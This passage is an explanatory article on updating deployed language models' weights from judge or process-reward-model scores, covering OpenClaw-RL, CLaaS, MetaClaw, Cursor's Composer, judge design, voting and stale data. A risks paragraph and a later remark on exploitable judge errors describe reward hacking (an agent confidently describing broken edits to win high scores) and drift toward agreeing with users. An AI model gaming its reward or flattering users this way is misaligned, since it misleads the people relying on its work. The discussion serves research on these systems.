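# Updating a language model's weights during deployment with rewards from a judge or process reward model

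## What does it mean for a deployed model to keep learning?

Continual learning means that a machine-learning model improves as it accumulates experience, without losing abilities it already had. Most deployed language models do not learn this way. Their developers leave the weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's output) unchanged between releases. Since 2025 a few groups have described systems that keep adjusting the weights while people use the model. These systems need a score for each piece of work, and some get it from a second language model.

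Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files, change them and run commands, to rename a setting. The agent changes the file without opening it first and overwrites a line that another program needs. The user replies, "You should have checked the file first." A second model, the judge, receives the edit and the reply and returns a score of −1. Overnight, a training program uses the score to adjust the agent's weights, so the next morning the user is working with a slightly different model, which is a little less likely to edit a file without opening it first in similar situations.

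The complaint in this example comes from *OpenClaw-RL*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own device, and tested the loop on simulated users. Their judge scores a turn +1, 0 or −1. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a similar loop commercially. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that each cycle turns billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction into rewards, and that Cursor ships a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. The report describes rewards derived from users' responses and mentions no language-model judge, so Composer is good evidence that the loop can run in production but weaker evidence about judges.

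### Other ways to adapt a model

The same complaint has a different fate under each of the methods that developers use today.

| Method | What happens after the complaint | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Nothing, unless the developer uses the conversation to train a later release | No effect before that release |
| Notes in the prompt | The agent's software adds "open a file before editing it" to later prompts | Until the note drops out of the prompt |
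| Periodic retraining on logs | The conversation waits in a log for the next training run | Until later training overwrites it |
| Test-time training with a reset | The model trains on the task at hand, then returns to its old weights | One task |
| Weight updates in deployment | A judge scores the edit, and the next update changes the weights | Until later updates overwrite it |

A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed until the next named release, typically a few months later (Jain et al., 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Praise or criticism in a chat doesn't change them. The apparent memory of a product such as Claude is a separate database of notes that the model can consult, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Fixed weights are useful because a customer who tested the model last week still has the same model this week. Gabe Goodhart, an architect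 at IBM, makes this point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* and warns that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

Some definitions of continual learning also include in-context adaptation, in which the agent keeps notes in the prompt. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives one definition for neural networks, in which the weights change, and another for language-model agents, which can also retain memories and skills in the software around the model. Notes require no training, and the agent can use them on its next task. But old and new notes have to share the prompt's limited space, and the model has to process all of them again each time. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no prompt space, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation and may help one task while hurting another. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test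 Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off and reports that notes alone helped more than weight updates alone, whereas *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite on a different kind of task.

Periodic retraining differs from live updating mostly in degree. Even Cursor, on its five-hour cycle, collects a batch of logs and then trains on it. With a shorter interval, the model being trained is identical or nearly identical to the one that produced the logs. A team that retrains every quarter is using logs of mistakes made by a model it may already have replaced.

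Test-time training here means training the model on the problem in front of it, for instance on a few worked examples or on its own repeated attempts, and then discarding the change. This can help with a hard puzzle, but it cannot teach an agent the conventions of a particular project, because the agent starts the next task from the old weights. The name is confusing because some authors use it for anything that changes weights after release.

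### The basic terms

The *policy* is the language model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. When a user asks the agent to rename a setting, its policy might give 0.7 to editing the file immediately and 0.3 to opening it first. A *rollout* is the record of one attempt at a task: the prompts, the model's outputs, the results of its tool calls and the user's replies. Training on a rollout changes the policy's probabilities.

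A *reward* is a number attached to what the policy did. Jain gives a small worked example from Tab, a Cursor feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Say the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

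0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Nobody writes the 25% rule into the model. A policy that maximises this reward follows the rule anyway, and a policy trained on carelessly chosen numbers would follow some other rule just as faithfully.

An *outcome reward* scores the result of a whole rollout. A *process reward* scores a single step, given the steps before it. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file, searches the project, finds the right file, edits it and passes the tests. The outcome reward might be +1 for the whole rollout, including the step that opened the wrong file. Process rewards could be −1 for opening the wrong file and +1 for the search that recovered from it. Process rewards give more detailed guidance, but somebody has to decide what counts as a step and what makes a step good.

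A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output. A *process reward model*, or PRM, is any model that scores each step. The two categories overlap, and Wang and colleagues use the names almost interchangeably. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a more useful distinction between scorers that output only a number and scorers that first write a critique and then derive a score from it. A PRM of the first type typically learns from many labelled steps. A general-purpose language model needs only written instructions to act as the second type, so a developer can set one up in an afternoon and revise the instructions the next day. However, a written critique takes longer to produce than a number.

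*On-policy data* are rollouts produced by the same weights that the trainer is updating. Suppose yesterday's weights edited without looking in seven cases out of ten and today's weights do so in one. Most of yesterday's complaints concern a habit that the model has largely lost, and further training against it may overshoot. On-policy data also matter mathematically because, as Jain explains, the standard formula for the direction of an update holds only when the actions come from the policy that the trainer is improving. Every update therefore makes the existing data a little stale, which is why Cursor puts so much effort into speed. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next step.

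A *LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter* is a small set of added weights that the trainer changes while the base model stays fixed. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. The trainer then adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 1.6%. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that no sensible number of sticky notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters are practical for deployed systems because an operator can load, swap or remove one without changing the base model.

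*KL divergence* measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. It is the sum, over all possible actions, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the old policy gave probabilities of 0.5 each to opening the file and editing immediately, a new policy with 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.02, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37. Some training methods penalize this divergence so that a few odd rewards cannot move the model far from where it started.

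### Why train on live work, and why with a judge

Much of the knowledge that makes an agent useful is specific to where it is deployed. A code repository has its own idioms, and a company's database has its own conventions about what each column means. None of this is in the public text that models train on before release. Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned how a database is organised can answer later questions with far fewer queries. Fallah and colleagues say that a deployed agent also has to keep adapting because user requests, tool definitions and environments change. For example, a tool that accepted a file name last month may require a full path today.

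Training on live work is also more realistic than training in simulation. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects, and Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well because a computer is easy to simulate. The user is much harder to simulate. Real users change their minds halfway through or leave out the one fact that matters. Training on real sessions removes the error that a simulated user would introduce, but each situation comes only once. In a simulator, the agent can try the same task sixteen times and compare the results, but developers won't ask customers to keep repeating a request for this purpose.

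Trainers use a judge because most live tasks have no answer key. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests or comparing a number, the trainer can use a *verifiable reward*. Liu and colleagues note that such checks usually depend on a known correct answer, and that many of them give only a single verdict at the end. A request like "Make this function easier to read" has no correct answer. Tab avoids this problem because its users press a key to accept a suggestion, which is already a usable signal. An agent that has worked for twenty minutes gets a sentence in reply, or a new request that implies the last attempt failed, and the judge has to turn those words into a number.

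Fallah and colleagues and Mirtaheri and colleagues took their rewards from automatic checks, so their experiments show only what updating the weights can do when the score is reliable. A judge's score may be wrong, and training will reinforce work that the judge wrongly scores highly as readily as it reinforces good work.

### How hard is continual learning?

People in and around the AI companies have disagreed about this since at least the middle of 2025. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the absence of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his show and found the models mediocre at jobs like picking clips. His human editors got better by noticing small things, but he had no way to help the models improve.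 He argued that written instructions are no substitute for this kind of learning, just as nobody learns the saxophone by reading notes on what the last student did wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In December 2025, he predicted on his podcast's website that laboratories would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

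Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the problem is easier and less important. Transformer reports that he described it in August 2025 as "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei gave a fuller argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that training before release gives models very broad skills, and that a prompt of a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thought these might be enough without any learning on the job, and that there was a "good chance" of solving learning on the job too within a year or two. Patel objected that coding is a special case, because the codebase already stores most of what a new employee would have to learn. Amodei replied that this supported his view, because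 the model reads the codebase and doesn't need six months to settle in.

The main question is whether what an employee learns in six months can be written down. If it can, a long prompt is enough and weight updates are a convenience. Patel's editors suggest that a good part of it cannot be written down, at least in work that depends on taste.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold that the world is too complex for any fixed model, so agents must update constantly. Sutton calls the loss of old abilities "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, proposes a different design, in which a controller decides when the system learns by watching and when it learns by acting.

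Cursor's loop shows that a company can update a model's weights from live use several times a day, which Patel saw no obvious way to do in June 2025. It doesn't settle the matter, because Patel wants a system that learns one person's taste from a handful of remarks, while Composer learns from billions of tokens of many people's work. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches. Wang and colleagues are working on something closer to what Patel wants, so far with simulated people.

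Existing loops carry three risks: reward hacking, forgetting and drift. In reward hacking, the measured reward rises but the work does not improve. For example, an agent might learn to describe broken edits confidently because the judge gives those summaries high scores. Forgetting is the loss of an ability the agent had before an update. Weeks of training on one firm's Python code, for instance, might leave it worse at SQL. Drift is a change in behaviour that nobody chose and that builds up over many updates, such as an increasing tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

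## How does a live rollout become a new set of weights?

A deployed model has to answer within seconds, but learning from the answer takes longer because the user has to react, the judge has to score the answer in light of the reaction, and the trainer has to collect enough scores to make an update worthwhile. Systems that learn in deployment therefore serve users and train at the same time. OpenClaw-RL is a useful example because the revised paper by Wang and colleagues gives pseudocode for the whole loop. Many secondary accounts describe the first version, which has the same basic architecture but a different training method and measure of success, so its figures don't apply to the revised version.

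### One turn through OpenClaw-RL

The agent software runs on the user's computer, and the language model runs on a server. They communicate through an API, a fixed format for requests between programs. The server doesn't store the conversation between requests, so each request must include any earlier text the model needs. Users can change their tools or switch agent software without anyone reconfiguring the server.

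In the example of the renamed setting, the loop runs like this:

1. The agent software sends the user's request, along with an identifier for the session. The policy replies with an edit, and the agent software applies it to the file.
2. The user types, "You should have checked the file first." The agent software sends this to the server as the next request. The server now has a reaction to the edit, which Wang and colleagues call the *next-state signal*. A tool's output or an error message can play the same role.
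3. The policy answers the complaint immediately. Meanwhile, a separate judge server receives the edit and the complaint and gives the edit a score of −1. If the complaint contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a short hint.
4. The edit, its score and any hint go into a buffer as one sample. A turn with a score of 0 and no hint adds nothing.
5. When the buffer holds 16 samples, the trainer updates the policy. The new weights go to the serving engine (the program that runs the model for users), and the server empties the buffer.

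The score for each answer comes from the user's next request, so users never fill in a rating form. The last answer of a session has no next request, so it gets no score. A user who gets what she wanted and leaves produces no sample for that answer, while a user with a broken file will probably write again. The samples may therefore make the agent's work look worse than it is.

Agent software also uses the model for housekeeping outside the conversation, such as organising its memory. Wang and colleagues call these requests *side turns*, and distinguish them from *main-line turns*, which are the agent's main responses and the results of its tools. The server answers side turns as usual but never trains on them. To see why, suppose the agent makes a bad edit, the software then asks the model to summarise the conversation, and the user writes, "That's wrong, change it back." If the server treated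 the summary as the previous turn, the judge would penalise a good summary for the bad edit. The session identifier prevents a similar mix-up between two users who write at the same moment.

### Why the parts run separately

OpenClaw-RL has four components: the policy server, the environment in which the agent acts (here, the user's own device), the judge and the trainer. They run asynchronously, so none of them waits for another to finish. The policy can answer one request while the judge scores an earlier turn and the trainer works on an even earlier batch.

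The simpler arrangement is to generate a batch of rollouts, score them, update the weights, and load the new weights before generating the next batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries, explains that developers have moved away from this arrangement because it leaves the GPUs reserved for training idle during generation. Generating 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model, for example, takes about 3.7 hours on one H100 data-centre GPU. With live users the delays would be worse, since users would have to wait while the model trained, and training would have to wait for users who were slow to reply.

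Separation also means that nobody has to wait for the judge, so an operator can use a larger model as the judge or have it vote several times on each turn. This requires extra hardware. In the personal-agent experiment, Wang and colleagues used eight GPUs for a policy with only four billion parameters. Four trained the policy, one ran the judge, one calculated probabilities that the trainer needed, and two answered users.

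The server may be halfway through an answer when the new weights arrive. Hugging Face describes several ways to handle this. The PipelineRL library changes the weights between two tokens, so an answer started with the old weights is finished with the new ones. Other libraries let current answers finish first. OpenClaw-RL is built on slime, which stops unfinished answers and either continues them from the partial text or tries them again. The OpenClaw-RL paper says only that the change happens at set boundaries and that users always see a consistent policy. In a blog post about the first version, Wang, Chen and colleagues add that the system stops sending samples to the trainer while it saves the new weights, then resumes. Since every request includes its own context, the weights can change in the middle of a conversation.

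### Three other schedules

CLaaS, a system built by Fallah and colleagues, keeps training as long as it has usable data. One GPU runs the agent and another does the training. A checking program gives each turn a reward, and both go into a *replay buffer*, a store of recent rollouts that the trainer can use more than once. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, the trainer draws 32 at random, updates a LoRA adapter, and draws again. The server loads the new adapter without stopping, which engineers call *hot reloading*.

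An update takes 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario takes the agent 30 to 60, so the trainer can run 3 to 12 updates during each scenario. Most of these updates reuse older examples. Examples expire after 25 updates, or after 50 with self-distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions it makes after seeing feedback. If the buffer holds 64 examples, each has a 50% chance of being selected at each update, so the trainer uses it about 12 times before it expires at 25 updates. The buffer can hold up to 512 examples, but the experiment could produce at most 300, from 100 scenarios of up to three turns each. If no new examples arrive, the old ones expire, and training stops once the buffer falls below 32.

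Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, take nearly the opposite approach and update the weights only while the user is away. A language model reads failed rollouts and writes short instructions, such as to make a backup before changing a file, which are added to the agent's prompts immediately. A cloud service later updates the weights by training a LoRA adapter with scores from a PRM. Loading new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so a scheduler waits for the sleeping hours the user has set, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's Google Calendar. If the user comes back early, the trainer saves its progress, even mid-batch, and resumes the next time the user is away.

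The trainer waits for both idle time and enough rollouts. Xia and colleagues expect weight updates to lag behind the written instructions by days or longer. This lag creates a problem specific to systems with written instructions. Suppose the agent overwrites a file on Monday without a backup, and by Tuesday its prompt tells it to make one. Training on Monday's low score would push the weights to correct a mistake that the prompt has already corrected. MetaClaw therefore labels each rollout with the version of the instructions then in force, and deletes older rollouts from the training buffer when the instructions change. If they change often, the buffer may rarely fill. The paper isn't entirely clear on this point, since it also describes the buffer as holding rollouts from several versions.

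Cursor updates its Composer model on a fixed production cycle. According to Jackson and colleagues, code in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and data pipelines turn the records into rewards. The trainer then adjusts all of the model's weights, whereas CLaaS and MetaClaw adjust only an adapter. Before release, Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it only if the tests show no significant regression. Each cycle takes about five hours, which allows at most four or five releases a day. The published loops of the other three systems include no such test, and those systems start using the new weights to answer users once an update finishes.

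| System | When an update starts | How long a rollout stays in use | When users get the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | The buffer holds 16 samples | One update | When the update finishes |
| CLaaS | The buffer holds at least 32 examples | Up to 25 or 50 updates | At the next hot reload |
| MetaClaw | The user is away and there are enough rollouts | Until the written instructions change | After training, with a brief interruption |
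| Composer | Cursor has collected billions of tokens | Cursor doesn't say | About every five hours, if the tests pass |

### What "after each rollout" means

None of the four systems makes one update per rollout, although people sometimes describe them as learning after each rollout or from every conversation. CLaaS comes closest because its trainer works continuously, but any given update may not include the newest rollout.

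Training waits for a large batch because the scores are noisy. Suppose one way of editing code satisfies 52% of users and another satisfies 50%. If a satisfied user counts as +1 and a dissatisfied user as −1, the average scores are 0.04 and 0. An average of 16 scores typically misses the true value by about 0.25, so the better method will often look worse. An average of 10,000 typically misses by about 0.01, which is small enough for the difference to start to show. Composer uses large batches because of this noise, and Jackson and colleagues need them even when all the data come from the current weights.

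OpenClaw-RL can learn from batches of 16 because its simulated users have simple preferences and state them with a consistency that real people rarely match. One simulated user, a teaching assistant, rejects any grading comment shorter than 100 tokens. The experiment shows that small batches can teach a clear, stable preference, but it gives little reason to expect that 16 reactions from real users would work as well.

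Cursor can have both large batches and frequent updates because it has so many users. Its Tab feature handled over 400 million requests a day when Jain and his colleagues described it in 2025. At that rate, each of Tab's 1.5- to 2-hour cycles covered roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

### Late feedback and stale data

The timeline below follows two users of one OpenClaw-RL server as it updates from weights A to weights B. The times are invented, but the order of events matches the published loop.

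| Time | Event | Weights in service | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ana asks for a setting to have a new name. The agent edits the file without opening it. | A | None yet |
| 09:02 | Ana complains, and the agent answers her. The judge scores the 09:00 edit −1. This is the sixteenth sample, so training starts. | A | The 09:00 edit, from A |
| 09:04 | Ben asks for a test, and the agent writes one. | A | None yet |
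| 09:06 | The trainer finishes weights B, and the server loads them. | B | None |
| 09:07 | Ana thanks the agent and asks for another change. The judge scores the 09:02 answer +1. | B | The 09:02 answer, from A |
| 11:30 | Ben comes back and says that the test works. The judge scores it +1. | B | The 09:04 test, from A |

The model answers Ana's complaint at 09:02 with weights that the complaint has not affected. The first answer the complaint can influence is the one at 09:07. The first two samples to arrive after the update both come from A, although the trainer is now updating B. Ben's sample is stale because he took over two hours to reply. Ana replied in five minutes, but her sample is also stale because the update happened between the model's answer and her reply.

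Hugging Face found three ways of handling old rollouts in the libraries it surveyed, and most production systems combine more than one. A trainer can label each rollout with the version of the weights that produced it and discard rollouts that are too old. It can limit how many rollouts wait in the queue, so that none gets very old. Or it can keep old rollouts and adjust their influence according to how likely the current weights are to produce the same text. CLaaS uses an age limit and this adjustment. OpenClaw-RL empties its buffer after every update, but its pseudocode has no age limit for samples like Ben's, whose score arrives late.

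Cursor mostly relies on speed. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, well within the five-hour training cycle. They expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. It will also apply to an older version of the model. If an agent works for eight hours and Cursor keeps its current pace, at least one new version will normally come out before the user sees the result. With a shorter training cycle, even more versions would come out in that time, since most of the delay comes from the task itself.

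### One shared model or one for each user?

Training one model on several people's sessions gives the trainer more data than training a separate model for each person. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches with three simulated people: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many one-task sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the person three sessions in a row. This took 15.0 sessions on average over five trials with separate models, and 10.3 sessions per person with one model learning from all three people at once.

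Part of the gain comes from more data. After 10.3 sessions with each person, the shared model has had about 31 sessions in total, while each separate model had only 15. But more data can't explain all of the gain, because sharing made almost no difference (29.7 sessions against 29.4) when the researchers trained only on the judge's hints and ignored its scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three goals are related, so progress on one helps with the others.

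The test was also an easy case for sharing weights between users. Each person had a different kind of task, so the request was enough to determine whether the model should be thorough or friendly. If two teachers sent identical requests but one wanted warm comments and the other wanted blunt ones, training for both would push the same weights in opposite directions. A shared model could satisfy both only if the prompt indicated which teacher was asking.

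Separate adapters avoid this conflict and take little storage. Hugging Face puts a typical adapter for a model of about seven billion parameters at roughly 50 megabytes. The full weights of such a model take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thousand personal adapters would need about 50 gigabytes, compared with about 14 terabytes for a thousand full copies. Personal weights also make MetaClaw's schedule possible, since a model shared by people in several time zones may never be idle.

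Personal adapters are difficult to train because one person produces so little data. Under OpenClaw-RL's rule, a hundred users with eight scored turns a day each would together trigger 50 updates a day, but a single user would trigger only one every two days. Personal weights also raise a privacy problem. Wang and colleagues warn that the weights may encode a user's private information, which would make them attractive to attackers.

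An adapter for each organisation would be a compromise. A firm's employees share a codebase and many of its conventions, and together they produce far more feedback than any one of them does. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations and types of work, but have not reported any results.

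## How does a judge or process reward model score a rollout?

The score attached to each sample is almost the only evidence the trainer has of whether the agent did good work. Developers can get this score from a general-purpose language model, given either short instructions or a detailed rubric. They can also train a process reward model on step labels that people provide or that a program computes by finishing the task many times from each step.

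### A judge with short instructions

OpenClaw-RL takes the simplest approach. In the personal-agent experiment, the judge is Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open model that is also the starting point for the policy. The judge receives the agent's output and the next-state signal, with a label that says whether the signal came from a user or a tool. Its instructions ask whether the output fulfilled the user's intent, and define three scores:

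- +1 if the task moved forward, for example because the user said thanks or a tool returned a result without an error
- −1 if the user asked for a correction, repeated the request in other words, or told the agent to try again, or if the action caused an error
- 0 if the next state is ambiguous, such as an unrelated follow-up

The judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The score can vary between runs, so the server runs the judge several times on the same input and uses the majority vote as the reward. Votes of +1, +1 and 0 give a reward of +1. Wang and colleagues don't say what happens if the votes are +1, 0 and −1.

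The judge's template doesn't include the user's original request, so the judge must infer from the user's reaction whether the agent did what the user wanted. This is easy when the user writes, "You should have checked the file first." It is harder when the user asks for a blue button, gets one, and then decides that green would look better. Under the judge's instructions, a change request counts as negative feedback, so the agent may get −1 for doing what the user asked.

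Tool results can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly overwrites a file with a tool call in one turn and tells the user in the next that it has finished. The tool reports that it saved the file, which the instructions treat as success, so the bad edit gets +1. The user complains after the closing message, so that message gets the −1.

The judge uses a second prompt to check whether the next state contains a usable correction and, if so, writes a hint of one to three sentences. "Thanks, looks good" earns +1 and "That's wrong" earns −1, but neither contains a correction. The complaint about the unopened file might produce the hint "Open a file before editing it." Wang and colleagues keep the two tests separate because a judge that had to extract a hint from every reply would write poor ones, which would destabilise the part of training that uses hints as targets. For tool-using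 agents, the hint must be one short sentence and must not reveal numbers or answers from the tool's output.

A larger judge hardly changed the results. The agent needed an average of 12.3 sessions to learn the simulated users' preferences with an eight-billion-parameter judge, and 12.5 with a four-billion-parameter one. These users complain so plainly that even a small model can probably tell when they are unhappy.

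### Rubrics and trained models

A rubric divides the judgment into smaller questions. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. The judge gives each rollout seven scores from 0 to 100, including how much of the task the agent completed, how many redundant steps it took, and how reliable the evidence of success is. It also assigns every step to one of nine classes, three of which count as errors. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one number, and a table written by people converts each class into a step score. A trainer can then rank a failed attempt that nearly succeeded above one that didn't come close.

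Long rollouts are hard to judge because the deciding detail may be in a single screenshot. Wan and colleagues tested this by keeping the deciding screenshot in the prompt and adding others from the same rollout. The judge did worse as they added more screenshots, but not when they added the same amount of random noise. SeekJudge therefore first converts the rollout into a text timeline. One part of the system then picks a screenshot and generates a specific question about it, another part answers, and they repeat this for up to eight rounds.

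A trained PRM learns from examples which steps are good. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, collected pairs of actions from the same point in a tool-using task, one correct and one plausible but wrong. In one pair, the wrong action used full paths to copy files, but the tool accepted only names in the current folder. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to choose the correct action, and shuffled the order of each pair so that the model could not learn to prefer the first option.

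On two sets of tools that the researchers had left out of training, the untrained model chose correctly about 65% of the time. Training it to imitate the labelled choices reduced this to 52%, while letting it reason for itself and rewarding correct choices raised it to 79%. Training a PRM to imitate labelled steps can thus teach it the quirks of a few tools, which is a problem for an agent whose users keep adding new ones.

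When a judge uses a longer scale, training that rewards only exact matches treats small and large errors alike. If the right score is 5, scores of 4 and 1 both count as failures. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalises the squared error instead, so the penalties are 1 and 16. It also averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. A judge that gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 2 therefore reports 3.2. With both changes, the correlation between a 32-billion-parameter judge and the reference scores rose by 18.3 points over the untrained model. The same averaging would work for scores of +1, 0 and −1, and would preserve some of the judge's uncertainty that is lost in a single vote.

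### Labels from finishing the task many times

Step labels are expensive because a person has to read each step in context. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method for mathematics problems, produces them automatically. A language model finishes a partial solution several times, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. If six out of eight succeed when the model continues from step 2, but only one out of eight when it continues from step 3, step 3 probably contains a mistake. A PRM trained on these labels can then score a new solution without finishing it many times.

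Liu and colleagues call this kind of label a *value* label because it estimates how much a step contributes to the final answer. A *correctness* label records only whether the step itself is right. For example, a step that repeats something the agent already knows may be correct without making success more likely. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human-labelled computer-use rollouts from the Youtu-Agent Team, also labels steps by value, but without the repeated attempts. Its annotators call a step correct if it makes success more likely.

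Math-Shepherd's method is a poor fit for live agents. Eight attempts from each of five steps means 40 extra attempts, and each needs a copy of the user's files as they were at that step. If the agent has sent an email, nobody can restore the state from before it was sent. The method also needs a known answer, which most live tasks lack. A developer also can't simply reuse a PRM trained on mathematics. On ToolPRMBench, the Math-Shepherd model chose the correct action in 50.9% of pairs, while random guessing would get 50%.

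### Finding the bad step

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a setting throughout a project, and the tests fail at the end, so the outcome reward is −1. A judge also scores each step, and the trainer adds each step's score to the outcome reward.

| Step | What comes back | Outcome reward | Step score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the old name | Three files use it | −1 | +1 | 0 |
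| 2. Open the configuration file | The file's contents | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3. Edit the configuration file | A list of changes, including an unrelated line that has disappeared | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4. Edit the other two files | A list of the expected changes | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5. Run the tests | One test fails | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The outcome reward is the same for all five steps, but the sum singles out step 3.

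OpenClaw-RL uses this sum for general agents, whose tasks have checkable results. If the judge votes several times on a step, the step score is the average vote, so votes of +1, +1 and −1 add one third. The paper's table of settings lists "majority vote" instead, under which the same votes would add 1. The difference affects only agents that operate a graphical desktop, because the judge votes three times on each of their steps and once on each step of the other agents. In the tool-using experiment, the judge also sees the problem and the earlier steps, and must choose between +1 and −1.

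Adding step scores raised the result from 0.19 to 0.25 for a tool-using agent on competition mathematics, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for a desktop agent. The second gain is small, and Wang and colleagues measured it on tasks from the agent's training set.

SeekJudge instead adds twice the average step score to the score for the whole rollout and gives every step the same total. With the numbers in the table, the average step score is 0.6, so all five steps get −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. A failed attempt with three bad steps would get −1.4. Since the trainer compares attempts at the same task, this rewards the attempt that came closer, but it doesn't identify the bad step.

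The judge could mark down the edit in step 3 of the table because the editor returned a list of changes. If the editor had returned only a message that the file was saved, a judge that looks at the next state would have had no reason to mark the edit down. It might have given −1 to step 5 instead, although running the tests was the right thing to do. A judge that waits until the end of the attempt has more evidence, but its scores arrive later. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluator of this kind, which scores all the steps once an attempt is over. The system stores those scores in a memory and does not update the weights.

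Step labels can also help a judge choose among finished attempts. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had several judges choose one of eight attempts at each question in a set of research questions. The judge DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chose correctly on 56.6% of questions when it considered only whether each attempt had succeeded, and on 64.2% when it also used its own step labels. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%, because none of the eight attempts was right on the remaining questions.

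### What voting can fix

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and each vote is independent of the others. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Three votes therefore give 89.6% accuracy, and five give 94.2%. But if the votes are always wrong in the same cases, accuracy stays at 80% no matter how many there are. If the votes are copies of one another half the time and independent the rest, three votes give 84.8%.

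OpenClaw-RL's votes come from one model with one prompt, so they probably share many errors. Voting helps when the judge reasons badly once, but not when its instructions are wrong about a case, as with the user who changed her mind about the blue button. It can also lower accuracy on the hardest cases. If a judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right 35% of the time.

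Varying the prompt should make judges' errors less alike. *CUARewardBench* combines judges with different prompts and requires them all to agree, which worked better than majority voting. When they agreed that a step was good, they were right 81.7% of the time, and for whole rollouts the figure was 89.8%. Three independent judges with 80% accuracy would be right in 98.5% of their unanimous verdicts, so the judges in this test were individually weaker, or shared errors, or both. The steps were also unusually difficult, since the annotators looked for bad actions that seemed reasonable. Requiring unanimity also leaves many cases without a verdict, since those three independent judges would agree only 52% of the time.

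Errors that remain after voting weaken the training signal. If the reward is 1 when the judge approves an action and 0 when it doesn't, a perfect judge gives good actions an average reward of 1 and bad actions an average of 0. A judge that approves 90% of good actions and 30% of bad ones gives averages of 0.9 and 0.3, so the gap that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 0.6. With rewards of +1 and −1, the gap shrinks by the same proportion, from 2 to 1.2. Training still moves in the right direction on average, but if other noise stays the same, it needs about 2.8 times as many samples (1 divided by 0.6²) to detect the difference.

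This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can control. If the policy can exploit those errors, it will only learn to do so faster with more data.

### How accurate are judges on agent tasks?

Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare judges with reference labels, but they measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Source | The judge's task | Strong result | Small model |
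|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Label 8,509 steps +1, 0 or −1 | 81.6% correct (Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking) | 60.0% (Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507) |
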